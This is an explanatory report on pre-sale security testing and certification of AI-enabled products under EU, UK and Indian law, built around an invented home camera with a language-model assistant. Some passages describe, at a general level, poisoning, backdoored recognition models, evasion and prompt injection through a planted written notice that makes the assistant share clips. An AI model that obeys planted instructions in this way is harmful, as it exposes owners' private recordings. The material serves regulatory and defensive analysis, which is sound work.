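# Security testing and certification of AI-enabled products before sale

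## What is checked before a product is sold, and by whom

In security testing and certification before sale, a maker, a laboratory or a public authority examines whether a product can resist attack. Governments have long run similar checks on toys, pressure vessels and electrical equipment to prevent injury. As household goods gained network connections, lawmakers and standards bodies extended the checks to cybersecurity, and more recently to AI-enabled products. These are devices or programs in which a trained model, on the device or in the cloud, performs part of the function, such as a doorbell that distinguishes visitors from cats or an office program that drafts replies using a language model in a data centre.

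Under some laws, the maker examines its own product and signs for the result. Other laws prohibit shipping any unit until a state laboratory has tested a sample or a regulator has cleared the product. Makers also pay to enter voluntary schemes because customers ask for the certificate. The words "certified secure" in an advertisement might refer to any of these arrangements.

### A home camera as an example

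An invented product helps to keep the arrangements apart: a home camera that connects to the household wifi and consists of five parts.

| Part | Where it runs | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware | In the camera | Operates the lens, microphone and network connection |
| Phone app | On the owner's phone | Shows the picture, manages the account, receives alerts |
| Recognition model | On a chip in the camera | Detects that a person is in view, without putting a name to the face |
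| AI assistant | On the maker's cloud servers, using another company's language model | Answers questions about recordings; shares clips and changes alert settings on request |
| Automatic updates | From the maker's servers | Install new firmware, app versions and recognition models, usually overnight |

The law partly determines what counts as part of such a product. In July 2026 the European Commission published guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for connected products. According to a summary of the guidance by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, an app that the owner installs on a phone is a product, but a web application that only opens in a browser is not, unless it supports the functions of a product. Cloud processing is part of the product if it happens remotely, the product would lose a function without it, and the maker designed the software or took responsibility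 for its design. The camera's assistant clearly meets the first two conditions, but the third is harder to judge because another company built the language model. According to another law firm's summary, Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), servers that distribute security updates do not count as part of the product's cloud processing, even though every camera runs the code they send.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, divides the camera differently. It mainly regulates the "AI system", which "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and it has separate rules for general-purpose models. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) applies this division to AI agents, which carry out chains of actions with little human involvement. When an agent is built on another company's model, the Act regulates the agent and the model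 separately, and their providers may be different companies with different duties. The camera's assistant, which can share clips and change settings, is built the same way.

### Where attackers can get in

An attacker may be able to compromise a product without attacking its AI. The firmware may accept a password that the factory set on every unit, or mishandle a malformed message from the network. A weak account check in the cloud can expose every customer's recordings. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note that many AI systems are vulnerable both to traditional attacks like these and to attacks that exploit the way a model learns from data.

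Poisoning happens during training. An attacker adds or alters training examples, or tampers with the model itself, so that the model learns something its maker did not intend. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a chosen pattern appears in its input. For example, a camera might detect everyone except a person wearing a particular print. A product can be poisoned even if its maker did its own training well, because companies often start from a model that someone else trained and inherit whatever is in it.

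An evasion attack uses an input made to mislead a finished model. The attacker changes an image, sometimes too slightly for a person to notice, and the model misclassifies it. Vassilev and colleagues cite cases in which models misidentified altered stop signs as speed limit signs and people wearing glasses as other people.

Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which the system treats text or other content it reads as an instruction to follow. The user may type the instruction, or a third party may plant it in material the system will later process, such as a web page or, for the home camera, a written notice within view of the lens. The harm depends largely on what the assistant is allowed to do. If it can only describe a recording, the owner gets a wrong answer, but the home camera's assistant can also share clips, so an injected instruction could make it share them without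 the owner's permission.

In an extraction attack, the attacker sends a model many queries and studies the replies. This may allow them to work out whether a given record was in the training data, reconstruct parts of that data, or learn how the model is built. Many of these attacks require only the access an ordinary customer has.

An examiner could in principle find poisoning, because it happens before the sale, but misleading images and planted instructions mostly arrive afterwards. Defences against these attacks are also less well proven than the best of conventional security. Designers of encryption can often prove that a scheme is secure under stated conditions, but Vassilev and colleagues report that no comparable proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms. Many defences are used because they appear to work, and a new technique may defeat them. Most ordinary software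 also lacks such a proof, but an engineer can usually find the faulty line and correct it.

### Placing on the market

In EU product law, duties that apply before sale must be met by the time a product is placed on the market, which means its first supply for distribution or use in the EU. The definition in *The Cyber Resilience Act*, as copied on the independent site cyberresilienceact.eu, covers supply in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not the customer pays.

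Most duties under the act apply from 11 December 2027. For physical goods, this deadline applies to each unit, not to the model range, so a camera that the maker first supplies to a shop in January 2028 must comply even if the maker has sold the identical model since 2025. When the shop resells that camera to a customer, the sale counts as making it available, but nobody has to assess it again.

Software has no units, so the Commission looks at versions. As Orrick explains, a maker places a program on the market when it first supplies the finished program. Later downloads of the same version do not count again. Variants with different components or functions are separate products. An update counts as a new placing on the market only if it is a substantial modification, a change large enough that EU law requires a new conformity assessment.

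*European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, traces this focus on the moment of first sale to the EU's general framework for product rules, which dates from 2008. A Commission evaluation in 2022 found that the framework might need updating, partly because repair and recycling change goods after they are first sold. The assumption that products stay the same after sale fits even less well for a camera that updates its own firmware.

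### Requirement, test, assessment, certificate, label

*Conformity assessment* (2020), the common vocabulary for this field kept by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, precisely defines most of the terms that people confuse. The rule that no two units of the camera may share a factory password shows how these terms differ.

That rule is a requirement, which the vocabulary defines as a "need or expectation that is stated". It may be in a law, a technical standard or a contract, but it is a legal requirement only if it is in a law. The rule does not determine who will check that it is met.

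A test determines some characteristic of a product by a set procedure. For example, a technician might unpack twenty cameras, then read out and record their passwords. The result describes those twenty cameras, and someone still has to decide what it means.

Conformity assessment is the whole process of determining whether a product meets its requirements. It may include tests, inspection of the design, an audit of the factory or a review of documents, and it ends in a decision on whether the product conforms. If the maker does the work itself, or hires an outside consultant who works under its control, the resulting statement is called a declaration and the whole procedure is called self-declaration.

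A certificate is a statement that a named version of a product, or an organisation's processes, met stated criteria on a stated date. The issuer is a third party, independent of the maker and with no interest in using the product. By itself, a certificate gives the buyer no contractual or other legal guarantee. ISO/IEC class some regulators with purchasers and consumer groups, as representatives of users, rather than as third parties. ISO/IEC have no special word for an approval from such a body, though people often call it a certificate too.

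A label is a mark or short statement to the buyer on the box or sales page. It may be based on a laboratory's report or only on the manufacturer's word. The CE marking, found on many products sold in Europe, is the manufacturer's indication that its product conforms to EU requirements. A CE marking on a camera's box does not by itself show that anyone outside the company has examined the camera.

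Whether the law requires a check does not determine how thorough the check is. The Cyber Resilience Act bars products that fail its security requirements from the EU market, but it lets the makers of many products do the assessment themselves. A smart card maker may have a laboratory attack its product for months under the Common Criteria, an international framework for evaluating IT products, even when no law requires it.

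### Harmonised standards and notified bodies

EU product laws tend to state their requirements broadly. The Cyber Resilience Act, for example, requires a product to have a level of cybersecurity appropriate to its risks, which gives engineers little guidance on details such as passwords. Harmonised standards supply that detail. The Commission asks the European standards organisations for a standard, their committees write it, and the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Once the standard is cited, a product that follows it has a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assume it meets the corresponding legal requirement unless someone shows otherwise.

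Applying these standards is legally voluntary (European Parliament, 2025). A maker may choose another technical solution but must then demonstrate itself that the solution satisfies the law, so following the standard is usually easier.

The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements that the standard covers. KAN's *Presumption of conformity*, advice from a German body that represents workplace safety in standard-setting, warns that citation in the Official Journal does not guarantee that a standard covers every necessary aspect. If a camera standard covered passwords and updates but not planted instructions, a maker that followed it fully would still have to find its own way to address them.

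Standards also arrive late. Ashton reports that a 2025 evaluation criticised slow delivery, which court rulings on the legal status of standards have made worse. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* overview schedules some of the act's standards for as late as 30 October 2027, six weeks before the act applies in full. As a fallback, several EU laws allow the Commission to write common specifications, which makers can use in much the same way as a standard. Industry groups dislike this. A political deal in June 2026 extended the power to more product laws, but limited it to 48 months and allowed the Commission to bypass the standards organisations only as a last resort.

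When the law requires an outside assessment, a notified body usually performs it. This is an independent organisation, often a commercial testing company, that an EU state has authorised to assess products under a particular law. Authorisation to assess radio equipment does not cover cybersecurity. The maker chooses and pays the body, which gives the body a reason to be lenient. The main safeguard is accreditation, in which a separate authority examines the body's competence and impartiality.

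Public authorities, rather than notified bodies, carry out market surveillance, which means they check products already on sale and can order their correction, withdrawal or recall. According to Ashton's figures, authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants across the EU in 2024, counting products of every kind. If a camera's manufacturer declared its conformity itself, such a check may be the only official examination the camera could get, and it will probably never be checked.

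### Four questions to ask of any regime

Any testing or certification regime is easier to judge once you know who must comply with it, who checks the product, what they examine, and how long the result remains valid.

The company named on the box often did not build the product. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a firm that has cameras made elsewhere and markets them under its own name is the manufacturer, with all of a manufacturer's duties. Importers and shops have duties of their own. A voluntary scheme binds a maker only once it applies, though a large customer that insists on the certificate can leave the maker little choice.

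Besides the examiner's independence, it matters who pays, who supervises the examiner, and whether anyone checks again if the maker's own statement is wrong.

Evaluators call the exact part and version they examine the target of evaluation, and it can be much smaller than the product. A certificate for a camera's security chip is no evidence about the phone app, and one for the manufacturer's management processes is no evidence about any particular camera. The assurance level indicates how thoroughly the evaluators looked and how capable an attacker they considered. It is separate from the range of functions examined, so a product with a long list of security functions may have had only a shallow examination.

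Some statements expire on a fixed date, and the body that issued a certificate can suspend or withdraw it. ISO/IEC use "surveillance" for repeated assessment that keeps a statement valid, which differs from market surveillance by public authorities. The maker may also have to handle vulnerabilities and supply security updates for a set support period, but a five-year support period does not extend the validity of a test result. The home camera will install new firmware within weeks of its sale, and the company behind the assistant's language model can replace that model without sending anything to the camera.

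## Mandatory requirements that manufacturers mostly assess themselves

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers almost any product that can exchange data with a device or network, from baby monitors to operating systems. Annex I of the act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), sets out the security requirements. Part I covers the product itself, and Part II covers how the manufacturer finds and fixes vulnerabilities. For most products, nobody outside the company has to check compliance with either part before the first sale.

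### Requirements for the product

Part I begins with a general duty to provide cybersecurity appropriate to the risks, then lists thirteen properties. A product must reach the market "without known exploitable vulnerabilities" and with secure default settings. It must be able to receive security updates, keep out unauthorised users, keep data confidential, and protect data, commands and programs from tampering. It must also limit the data it collects, reduce the ways an attacker can get in, keep basic functions running after an incident, and let the owner permanently erase everything on it.

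A home camera would fail these requirements if every unit had the same factory password, or if its cloud service showed recordings to anyone who guessed a customer number. The maker must include the cloud service in its assessment because the European Commission's November 2026 announcement, *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, lists the storage and retrieval of a connected camera's recordings as an example of covered processing.

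A product can satisfy the ban on known exploitable vulnerabilities and still contain serious flaws. Under the act, a vulnerability is exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions", but the act does not define "known". A maker that barely looks for vulnerabilities will know of fewer, although it could not plausibly claim ignorance of one listed in a public database. If a researcher discovers a new flaw a week after the camera goes on sale, that does not make the earlier sale unlawful, but the maker's duties after sale then apply.

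The AI assistant is a harder case, because engineers know that language models in general are open to prompt injection. Annex I does not mention AI, so only its general wording applies. If a written notice held up to the lens can make the assistant send clips to a stranger, the maker would struggle to deny that the camera has a known exploitable vulnerability. If the owner has to approve each transfer on the phone, an attacker gains much less from the same weakness, and the maker has a better argument.

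### The maker's own risk assessment

The thirteen properties are required "where applicable", based on a cybersecurity risk assessment that the manufacturer carries out. Under Article 13, as copied on cyberresilienceact.eu, the assessment must consider the product's intended purpose and foreseeable use, its operating environment, what needs protecting, and how long people will use it. The manufacturer then records whether each property applies and how the product achieves it, and clearly justifies any it leaves out.

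This allows a lawn mower to have lighter protection than a door lock. It also lets the manufacturer decide part of what its product is assessed against. If the camera's risk assessment overlooks attacks that use written notices, the rest of the file can be complete and consistent without mentioning them. An outside reader would have to think of the attack independently to notice the omission.

*Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes this work on a real product that monitors a company's computers for attacks and uses a language model to choose how to respond. Six engineers listed the threats using three established methods. None covered prompt manipulation, unsafe autonomous actions or gradual changes in the model's behaviour, so the team took those from a separate catalogue of AI controls.

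The team then had to decide which requirement in Annex I each threat came under. They linked the AI threats to the manufacturer's general duties and to the duty to minimise a product's negative impact on the availability of other devices' services. These duties fit prompt manipulation only loosely, and for the camera, the requirement to protect commands against manipulation that the user did not authorise looks closer. Two competent teams could reasonably assign the same attack to different requirements, and a team using only the standard methods might not list it at all.

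Most of the gaps Koutidis and colleagues found were in the paperwork. For example, a security control existed, but nobody had approved the policy behind it or indexed the evidence that it worked. The pilot prepared the company for the CRA but was not intended to establish that the product conformed.

### The duty to test

Part II requires manufacturers to "apply effective and regular tests and reviews" of a product's security. It does not specify how to test, how often, or who should do it. A manufacturer could run automated scanners, pay specialists to attack the product, or both, but it must be able to defend its choice as effective. The technical file must contain reports of the tests used to verify conformity.

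For the monitoring product, the engineers ran five scanners, which listed the software components, looked them up in a database of known vulnerabilities, searched the source code for errors, probed the running web interface and checked the separation of networks. The team added earlier penetration-test reports and records of tests on the AI component's kill switch, which were the only tests that dealt specifically with the AI.

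Part II also requires a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a product. The list must cover at least the top-level dependencies, which are the components the product uses directly. Article 13 also requires makers to exercise due diligence when they build in components from other companies. If the camera's recognition model began as someone else's trained model, the maker would have to take care that that model did not compromise the camera. The article does not specify what this involves for a trained model.

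### Internal control, type examination and full quality assurance

Under internal control, or module A, the manufacturer does the whole assessment itself. It assembles a technical file with a description of the product and its design, the risk assessment, the standards it applied or the solutions it used instead, and the test reports. It must also ensure that development, production and vulnerability handling meet the requirements. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity and puts the CE marking on every unit.

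The manufacturer keeps the file for ten years or the support period, whichever is longer. A market surveillance authority can demand it but must give reasons. Buyers may receive only a one-sentence declaration and a web address for the full version. Shops must check that the CE marking and the required documents are present, but have no duty to test the product.

For type examination, or module B, the maker applies to one notified body of its choice and submits the technical file with supporting evidence, which may include results from its own laboratory. The body reviews the design and the vulnerability handling, and examines specimens of one or more critical parts. It checks that the maker correctly followed any harmonised standard it used, and that any solution the maker devised itself meets the requirement. The act calls for "appropriate examinations and tests", which leaves the body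 considerable discretion over how hard to attack the product.

If the result is satisfactory, the notified body issues a certificate for that type. Its evaluation report stays confidential unless the maker agrees to release it, although the Commission and national governments can request the results. The maker then follows module C, which requires it to ensure and declare that each unit it produces matches the approved type. Nobody outside the company has to test units from the production line, but the notified body periodically audits the vulnerability handling and must approve modifications that may affect conformity.

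Under full quality assurance, or module H, a notified body reviews the manufacturer's procedures for design, production, testing and vulnerability handling, and visits its premises. At least one auditor must have experience with the type of product. The manufacturer supplies technical documentation for one model in each product category, which the auditors use to judge whether it can identify the requirements and check its products against them. Once the body has approved the quality system, the manufacturer assesses each product itself, subject to periodic audits. This route probably suits a company with dozens of similar cameras better than one with a single model.

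The CE marking gives buyers little information about which assessment route a manufacturer took. A notified body's number appears beside the marking only under full quality assurance. A camera that went through type examination carries the same marking as one its maker assessed alone, so a buyer has to check the full declaration of conformity for the body's name.

### Sorting a mower, a camera, a firewall and a meter gateway

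A product's assessment route depends on its class. Annex III of the CRA lists "important" products in two classes, and Annex IV lists "critical" ones. All other products the act covers fall into the default class. The lists are short, so self-assessment is enough for the large majority of products, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 11 June 2026, the CRA's Rules on Notified Bodies Started to Apply* (2026).

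A product belongs to a listed category if it has that category's core functionality, which is judged by what the product is mainly for. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2392* (2025) gives technical descriptions of the categories. Building a listed product into a larger one does not by itself move the larger product into a stricter class.

A robot lawn mower's function, cutting grass, appears on neither list, so its maker may use internal control. The home camera falls under "smart home products with security functionalities", a class I category that expressly includes security cameras. Firewalls are in class II. A smart-meter gateway, the device that links a building's meters to outside systems, is a critical product.

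| Product | CRA class | Available routes |
|---|---|---|
| Robot lawn mower | Default | Internal control, or a stricter route if the maker prefers |
| Home camera | Important, class I | Internal control if recognised standards or an equivalent cover the requirements; otherwise B+C or H |
| Firewall | Important, class II | B+C, H, or an applicable European certificate at assurance level "substantial" or above |
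| Smart-meter gateway | Critical | The same as for a firewall, unless the Commission makes a European certificate compulsory |

Firewalls show how the core-functionality test may work in practice. *Current status of standardisation for the Cyber Resilience Act*, an overview by IBF Solutions, which sells product-compliance software, reports on a seminar held by the European standards organisations. The speakers treated monitoring network traffic and blocking unauthorised communication as a firewall's core function, and dashboards, analytics and load balancing as additional functions, which evaluators would assess against more general requirements. An AI model that summarised alerts would presumably also count as an additional function.

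As an exception, the maker of free and open-source software may use internal control even for a product listed in Annex III, provided it publishes the technical documentation when the product enters the market. A company could therefore sell an open-source firewall without involving a notified body, while a competitor selling a closed-source one could not.

Adding an AI function does not change a product's class unless it changes what the product is mainly for. A mower stays in the same class if it learns to recognise hedgehogs, but it could move into class I if its maker redesigned it to patrol the garden at night and sold it as a burglar alarm. The camera is in class I with or without its recognition model. "Smart home general purpose virtual assistants" are also in class I, but the camera's assistant probably does not qualify as general-purpose because it handles only the camera's recordings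 and settings. The camera would be in class I either way.

The classes therefore reflect how much harm a compromised product could do and largely ignore how hard the product is to test. A mower with a language model that reads web pages and sends messages may have a vulnerability that specialists cannot reliably fix, yet the CRA lets the manufacturer assess it without outside review. Separate duties may apply if the AI Act classifies the system as high-risk.

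### When the camera's maker may sign for itself

The camera's maker may use internal control if it fully applies harmonised standards that cover the requirements and that the European Commission has cited in the Official Journal. It could instead apply common specifications, which the Commission issues as a substitute for standards, or use a suitable European cybersecurity certification scheme at assurance level "substantial" or above. The Commission planned an act for the last quarter of 2026 to specify when certificates under the EU's Common Criteria scheme give a presumption of conformity with the CRA.

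If no such standard exists, or if the maker applies one only in part, the maker must go to a notified body for the requirements not covered. Suppose a cited standard covers passwords, encryption and updates, and the maker follows it except on encryption, where it uses its own design. Article 32 then requires an outside assessment "with regard to those essential cybersecurity requirements", here the ones on encryption, and the maker can still rely on the standard for the rest.

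Koutidis and colleagues name internal control as the route for their monitoring product, which is in class I, and contrast it with class II, where outside assessment is compulsory. But a class I product can use internal control only if its maker meets the condition on standards or qualifies for the open-source exception. The standards for that category were still drafts in autumn 2026.

How the camera's AI assistant must be assessed depends largely on whether the eventual standard covers planted instructions. If it does not, the maker needs a notified body on that point only if Annex I requires this camera to protect against such instructions. The maker first judges whether it does in its own risk assessment.

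### Standards and assessors in December 2026

EN 40000-1-2, the first standard written for the CRA, came out on 18 November 2026. It sets out general principles for managing cybersecurity from design to decommissioning, and a companion standard defines the vocabulary. In its announcement, the Commission presented the standard as a tool for organising a manufacturer's processes and did not mention citation in the Official Journal. According to IBF Solutions, there were no plans to cite it as of 16 November. A camera maker can use the standard to organise its work and documentation, but following it does not give a presumption of conformity.

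IBF Solutions expects only one general standard to be cited, EN 40000-1-3 on vulnerability handling, which was still a draft. Its citation would help mainly with Part II of Annex I. Another general standard, EN 40000-1-4, is to contain the technical security controls, but it is among those not due until October 2027.

The camera's maker is therefore more likely to rely on a product-specific standard. In August 2026 ETSI, the European standards organisation for telecommunications, released final drafts of 17 standards, including one for smart home security systems and one for firewalls. *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA* (Poireault, 2026) reported that comment periods would close between mid-September and mid-November, and that ETSI expected final versions by December. Using the standards is voluntary, as with other harmonised standards, although the article says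 vendors "will have to meet" them. Following them gives no presumption of conformity until the Commission cites them.

IBF Solutions reports that on 10 November the Commission extended the 30 October deadline for all the product-specific standards by three months. In total, more than 30 CRA standards are in preparation.

Notified bodies are late as well. The rules for authorising them took effect on 11 June 2026, but cyberresilienceact.eu found none listed for the CRA in the Commission's database on 26 June or at its next check on 8 September. EU countries are supposed to try to have enough bodies by 11 December 2026. European Accreditation, the association of national accreditation bodies, had earlier expected them to meet that target, though it named the lack of harmonised standards as a difficulty.

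Authorising a testing company takes months. Once a national authority has approved it, the other EU countries and the Commission have two weeks to object if the company is accredited, and two months if it is not. *Technical Competence Requirements* (2026), published by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, sets out what assessors should know. Finland's national cyber security centre, NCSC-FI, has warned that a shortage of assessment capacity could jeopardise products' entry to the market.

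The two delays make each other worse. If the Commission cites the smart home standard in time, most makers of home cameras can assess their own products. Otherwise, they will need notified bodies in the same months as makers of firewalls and other class II products. The assessment duty applies only from 11 December 2027, so it doesn't stop anyone selling a camera today. But a maker that plans to launch in early 2028 has to choose its assessment route well in advance, perhaps without knowing whether there will be a standard to follow.

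### Products outside the act

The CRA does not apply to medical devices (including those for laboratory diagnosis), motor vehicles covered by the EU's vehicle safety rules, certified aviation products or marine equipment, all of which have their own laws. The Commission can limit the CRA for other products if sector rules give at least the same protection. The act also excludes products made exclusively for defence or national security, products designed to process classified information, and identical spare parts.

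Some AI services also fall outside the CRA, such as a chatbot that people use only in a browser and that is not part of a connected product. The CRA's recitals also exclude cloud services designed and developed outside the responsibility of a product's manufacturer. The company that provides the camera's language model may therefore have no CRA duties for it, but the camera's maker must still ensure that the whole camera is secure.

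### The radio equipment rules

The camera's wifi makes it radio equipment, so an earlier set of EU security rules already applies to it. Since 1 August 2025, Delegated Regulation 2022/30 has required internet-connected radio equipment not to harm the network or misuse its resources. Equipment that processes personal data must also protect privacy, and equipment that transfers money must protect against fraud. The camera must meet the first two requirements, and the third only if the owner can make payments with it. These rules do not cover products without a radio, such as a password manager or a wired firewall.

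The harmonised standard for these rules is EN 18031, which has one part for each of the three requirements. The Commission cited it in January 2025 with restrictions. A product that lets its user choose not to set or use a password gets no presumption of conformity from the standard's password clauses. Certain toys and childcare products get no presumption of conformity on access control if the standard's solution would not ensure control by a parent or guardian. The Commission also judged the standard's criteria for secure updates insufficient on their own for equipment that handles money.

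These restrictions affect who has to examine the product. Under the radio rules, a maker may use internal control for the security requirements only if it fully applies cited standards. The home camera's maker can follow EN 18031 and do its own assessment if the camera forces its owner to set a password, but it needs a notified body if the owner can skip that step. The CRA applies the same rule to class I products, and similar restrictions could reappear when the Commission cites the new standards. According to IBF Solutions, the new general standards also take many of their requirements from EN 18031.

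### The UK's PSTI Act

The UK's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022, usually shortened to PSTI Act, demands much less. Its security rules have applied to most connected consumer products since 29 April 2024, and there are three of them:

- Each unit must have its own password, or the user must set one. Easily guessed sequences do not count as unique.
- The maker must publish a contact for reporting security problems and explain when the person reporting will receive an acknowledgement and updates.
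- The maker must publish the minimum period for which it will supply security updates, with an end date.

The product must come with a statement of compliance, in which the manufacturer declares that, in its opinion, it has met the requirements. The law does not require a laboratory test or an independent assessor. The Office for Product Safety and Standards enforces the rules, and penalties can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

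An official can check much of a manufacturer's compliance with the UK rules by reading its website and unpacking a few cameras. This makes the rules cheap to follow and enforce, but they omit most of what Annex I of the CRA covers. They do not require encrypted recordings or a secure cloud service, and they set no minimum update period. A camera could lawfully carry a UK statement of compliance even if its assistant obeyed any written instruction shown to the lens.

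### What a self-declaration establishes

A manufacturer that signs an EU declaration of conformity claims that its product meets the requirements and takes legal responsibility for the product's compliance. It should hold a file supporting that claim, which an authority can request and compare with the product. If the claim is wrong, the authority can order changes or a recall. Fines for breaching the CRA's essential requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

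The signature gives honest manufacturers a reason to look for problems. It also deters careless ones, because they have something to lose, but how much depends on how likely anyone is to ask for the file. A buyer choosing between two self-declared cameras can't tell from the signatures which manufacturer, if either, tested its AI assistant against planted instructions.

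## Products that a state laboratory or regulator must clear before sale

Prior clearance means that someone other than the maker must approve a product before it goes on sale. The EU will require this for firewalls, which a notified body must assess, but the maker of a home camera may be able to assess its own product. In India, a maker needs a laboratory report and official approval before it can sell an internet-connected camera.

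A laboratory or regulator can examine the product itself or review the maker's evidence about it. In India, laboratory staff try to make a sample camera run altered firmware. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a connected medical device may go on sale, works mostly from documents. The company runs the tests, and FDA staff judge whether the results are convincing. A laboratory can catch a false claim about the sample it tests, but it usually follows a fixed list of tests. FDA reviewers can question any part of a design, though they depend on what the company looked for and wrote down.

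### How a camera gets approved in India

In April 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) added security rules, called the Essential Requirements, to an order that already covered the electrical safety of CCTV cameras. The website TaxGuru reprints the text. A maker must submit test reports from a laboratory recognised by the Bureau of Indian Standards (BIS), the national standards body, before it can use the BIS mark.

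Under the process outlined by STQC (2024), the ministry's testing and certification directorate, BIS receives the request and passes it to STQC, which assigns a laboratory. The laboratory tests the camera once it has received payment, and BIS issues the certificate based on the report. Because the government chooses the laboratory, the laboratory has one less reason to be lenient than an EU notified body, which the maker chooses.

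The outline also assigned each job a validator, a second expert who works alongside the laboratory. In December 2025, STQC's *Streamlining of Test & Evaluation Procedure for CCTV Cameras* (2025) told laboratories that the compulsory scheme does not require validation. Only a separate certificate for cameras that government bodies buy still requires it. According to the letter, some applicants insisted on finishing the compulsory tests first, apparently to defer or avoid the validator. A camera sold only to households can therefore go on sale on one laboratory's judgement.

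STQC's *Product Series Details* (2024) allows one approval to cover several models only if they share the same main chip, the same layout of security-related circuits and exactly the same firmware. Lenses and housings may differ. The laboratory confirms that the firmware matches by using a hash, a short fingerprint of the software that changes if any part of the software does. The certificate must state the hash, the firmware version and the chip's country of origin, so it identifies the evaluated product unusually precisely.

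Analogue cameras are exempt from the security requirements (MPR, *Revised BIS Compliance Rules exempt Analog CCTV Cameras from ER-01 in India*, 2025), and the ministry can exempt highly specialised equipment. India is also more lenient with the router that connects the camera to the internet. Under a temporary scheme, router makers can submit a declaration that their equipment meets most of the security requirements. The Department of Telecommunications (2025) extended this scheme for two years from January 2026.

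### What the laboratory tests

For most of the 30 requirements, STQC's *Procedure for CCTV Testing Evaluation and Certification* (2024) sets out what the laboratory does and which documents the maker must supply. STQC wrote the procedure for government purchases, but the compulsory order uses the same requirements.

Nine of them concern hardware. Circuit boards often have debugging ports left over from development, and an attacker who gets hold of a camera could use one to copy its memory. The laboratory looks up the ports in the chip's datasheet, tries them with a hardware debugger, and audits the factory to confirm that workers disable them during production. It also starts the camera with genuine software and then with a tampered copy, which the camera must refuse to run.

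Each camera must have its own cryptographic keys. The laboratory reviews the code and audits how the maker creates, stores and destroys these keys. Testers also try to intercept and decrypt the camera's traffic with its server. The camera fails if its main chip has a protected area for secrets but the maker has left it switched off. If the chip has no such area, the laboratory skips this check, but the maker must still protect the keys with strong encryption.

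Twelve requirements cover firmware. The camera must install a valid update, reject a tampered one, and block a return to an older version, because old versions may contain flaws that attackers already know about. The laboratory also scans the firmware to check the maker's list of third-party components, then looks those components up in public vulnerability databases. But *Timelines for updation/fixing of End-of-Life (EOL) Libraries in CCTV Camera Firmware*, a notice on a compliance consultancy's website, reports that audits under India's compulsory scheme found most models still using libraries whose developers no longer supply security fixes.

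The maker must also let testers review its source code. They run an analysis tool over the code and read parts of it, looking for unsafe programming functions and for passwords hidden in the software, including in components from other companies. STQC recommends that the maker's engineers bring the code to the laboratory and run the laboratory's tool there. They may instead demonstrate a review with their own tool or give the testers remote access to their systems. These options let the maker show its code without leaving a copy, but if the camera uses a proprietary network protocol, the maker must hand over the source code for it.

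Even in this regime, laboratories check seven requirements, mostly on suppliers and malware controls, mainly by reviewing documents. The maker's staff attend many of the tests. BIS's *Test Report for ER 01:2024 Essential Requirements for security of CCTV* (2024), the official template, has separate columns for test cases passed, failed and not run.

### The home camera in an Indian laboratory

The tests reach the five parts of the home camera very unevenly.

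| Part | What the Indian tests examine |
|---|---|
| Firmware | Debugging ports, keys, startup, source code, known vulnerabilities |
| Phone app | Nothing specific to it |
| Recognition model | Whether someone has tampered with the firmware that contains it |
| AI assistant | The camera's connection to the maker's servers |
| Automatic updates | Signatures, protection against old versions, the maker's update procedure |

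None of the 30 requirements mentions a trained model. If the recognition model is part of the firmware, the hash and signature checks protect it against later tampering, but they don't detect faults it already had. If poisoned training data had given the model a backdoor, the laboratory would still record the model's hash and confirm that nobody could replace it. A code review would also miss the backdoor, because a tool that searches for hidden passwords would not find one spread across the model's numerical values.

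For the assistant, the detailed list of tests covers only the camera's connection to the maker's server. The laboratory checks that the camera encrypts what it sends and verifies that it has reached the right server. It does not have to check whether the server shows one customer another's recordings, or how the language model responds when the camera sees a written instruction to share a clip. The order also calls for penetration testing in general terms, so a laboratory could test the model with such an instruction, but the detailed list does not require it.

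### Where the parts come from

The requirements specify "trusted sources" for critical hardware. STQC's *Guidance on supply chain security aspects covered in the Essential Requirements* sets a much stricter rule for cameras that government bodies buy. Laboratories must check invoices and technical literature to verify that the main chip and firmware do not come from "Land Border Sharing Countries", a group that includes China.

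The rules for cameras sold to the public are less clear. MeitY told parliament in *Government has strengthened the legal framework pertaining to network security* (2026) that makers must document the origin of critical components, which is a disclosure requirement. *From Regulation to Rumour*, in the trade magazine Security Today, notes that no government notification explicitly bans Chinese camera companies. But industry executives told the Economic Times that the government refuses to certify products from Hikvision, Dahua and TP-Link, or any camera with a Chinese chipset, according to Free Press Journal's *India's New CCTV Component Norms May End Chinese Presence From Market*. If the executives are right, officials are applying a ban that is not in the published requirements for household cameras.

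Checking a component's origin also serves a different purpose from testing it. A laboratory cannot rule out a hidden function in a complex chip, so a government may prefer to exclude suppliers that a rival state could pressure. This is the better argument for the check, because an invoice from Taiwan does not show that a chip is free of flaws. Since the government is judging the supplier, a Chinese manufacturer cannot overturn the exclusion by making a more secure camera.

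### The end of the exemptions

The requirements were due to apply six months after the April 2024 order, but MeitY's *Extension in timelines for the implementation* (2024) postponed them to 9 April 2025. At a meeting on 21 April 2025, industry representatives asked for more time. The ministry refused, according to Aleph India's *Government Declines Deadline Extension for CCTV Cybersecurity Certification, Impacting MSMEs* (2025). The consultancy says the refusal caused difficulty for small Indian firms that depended on Chinese components and for the Chinese makers.

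A month later, the ministry did temporarily relax the rule to let traders sell off existing stock. It withdrew the relaxation in a memorandum of 16 January 2026, and from 1 April 2026 shops could no longer sell uncertified imported cameras. The ministry had counted 507 certified models a week before the April deadline.

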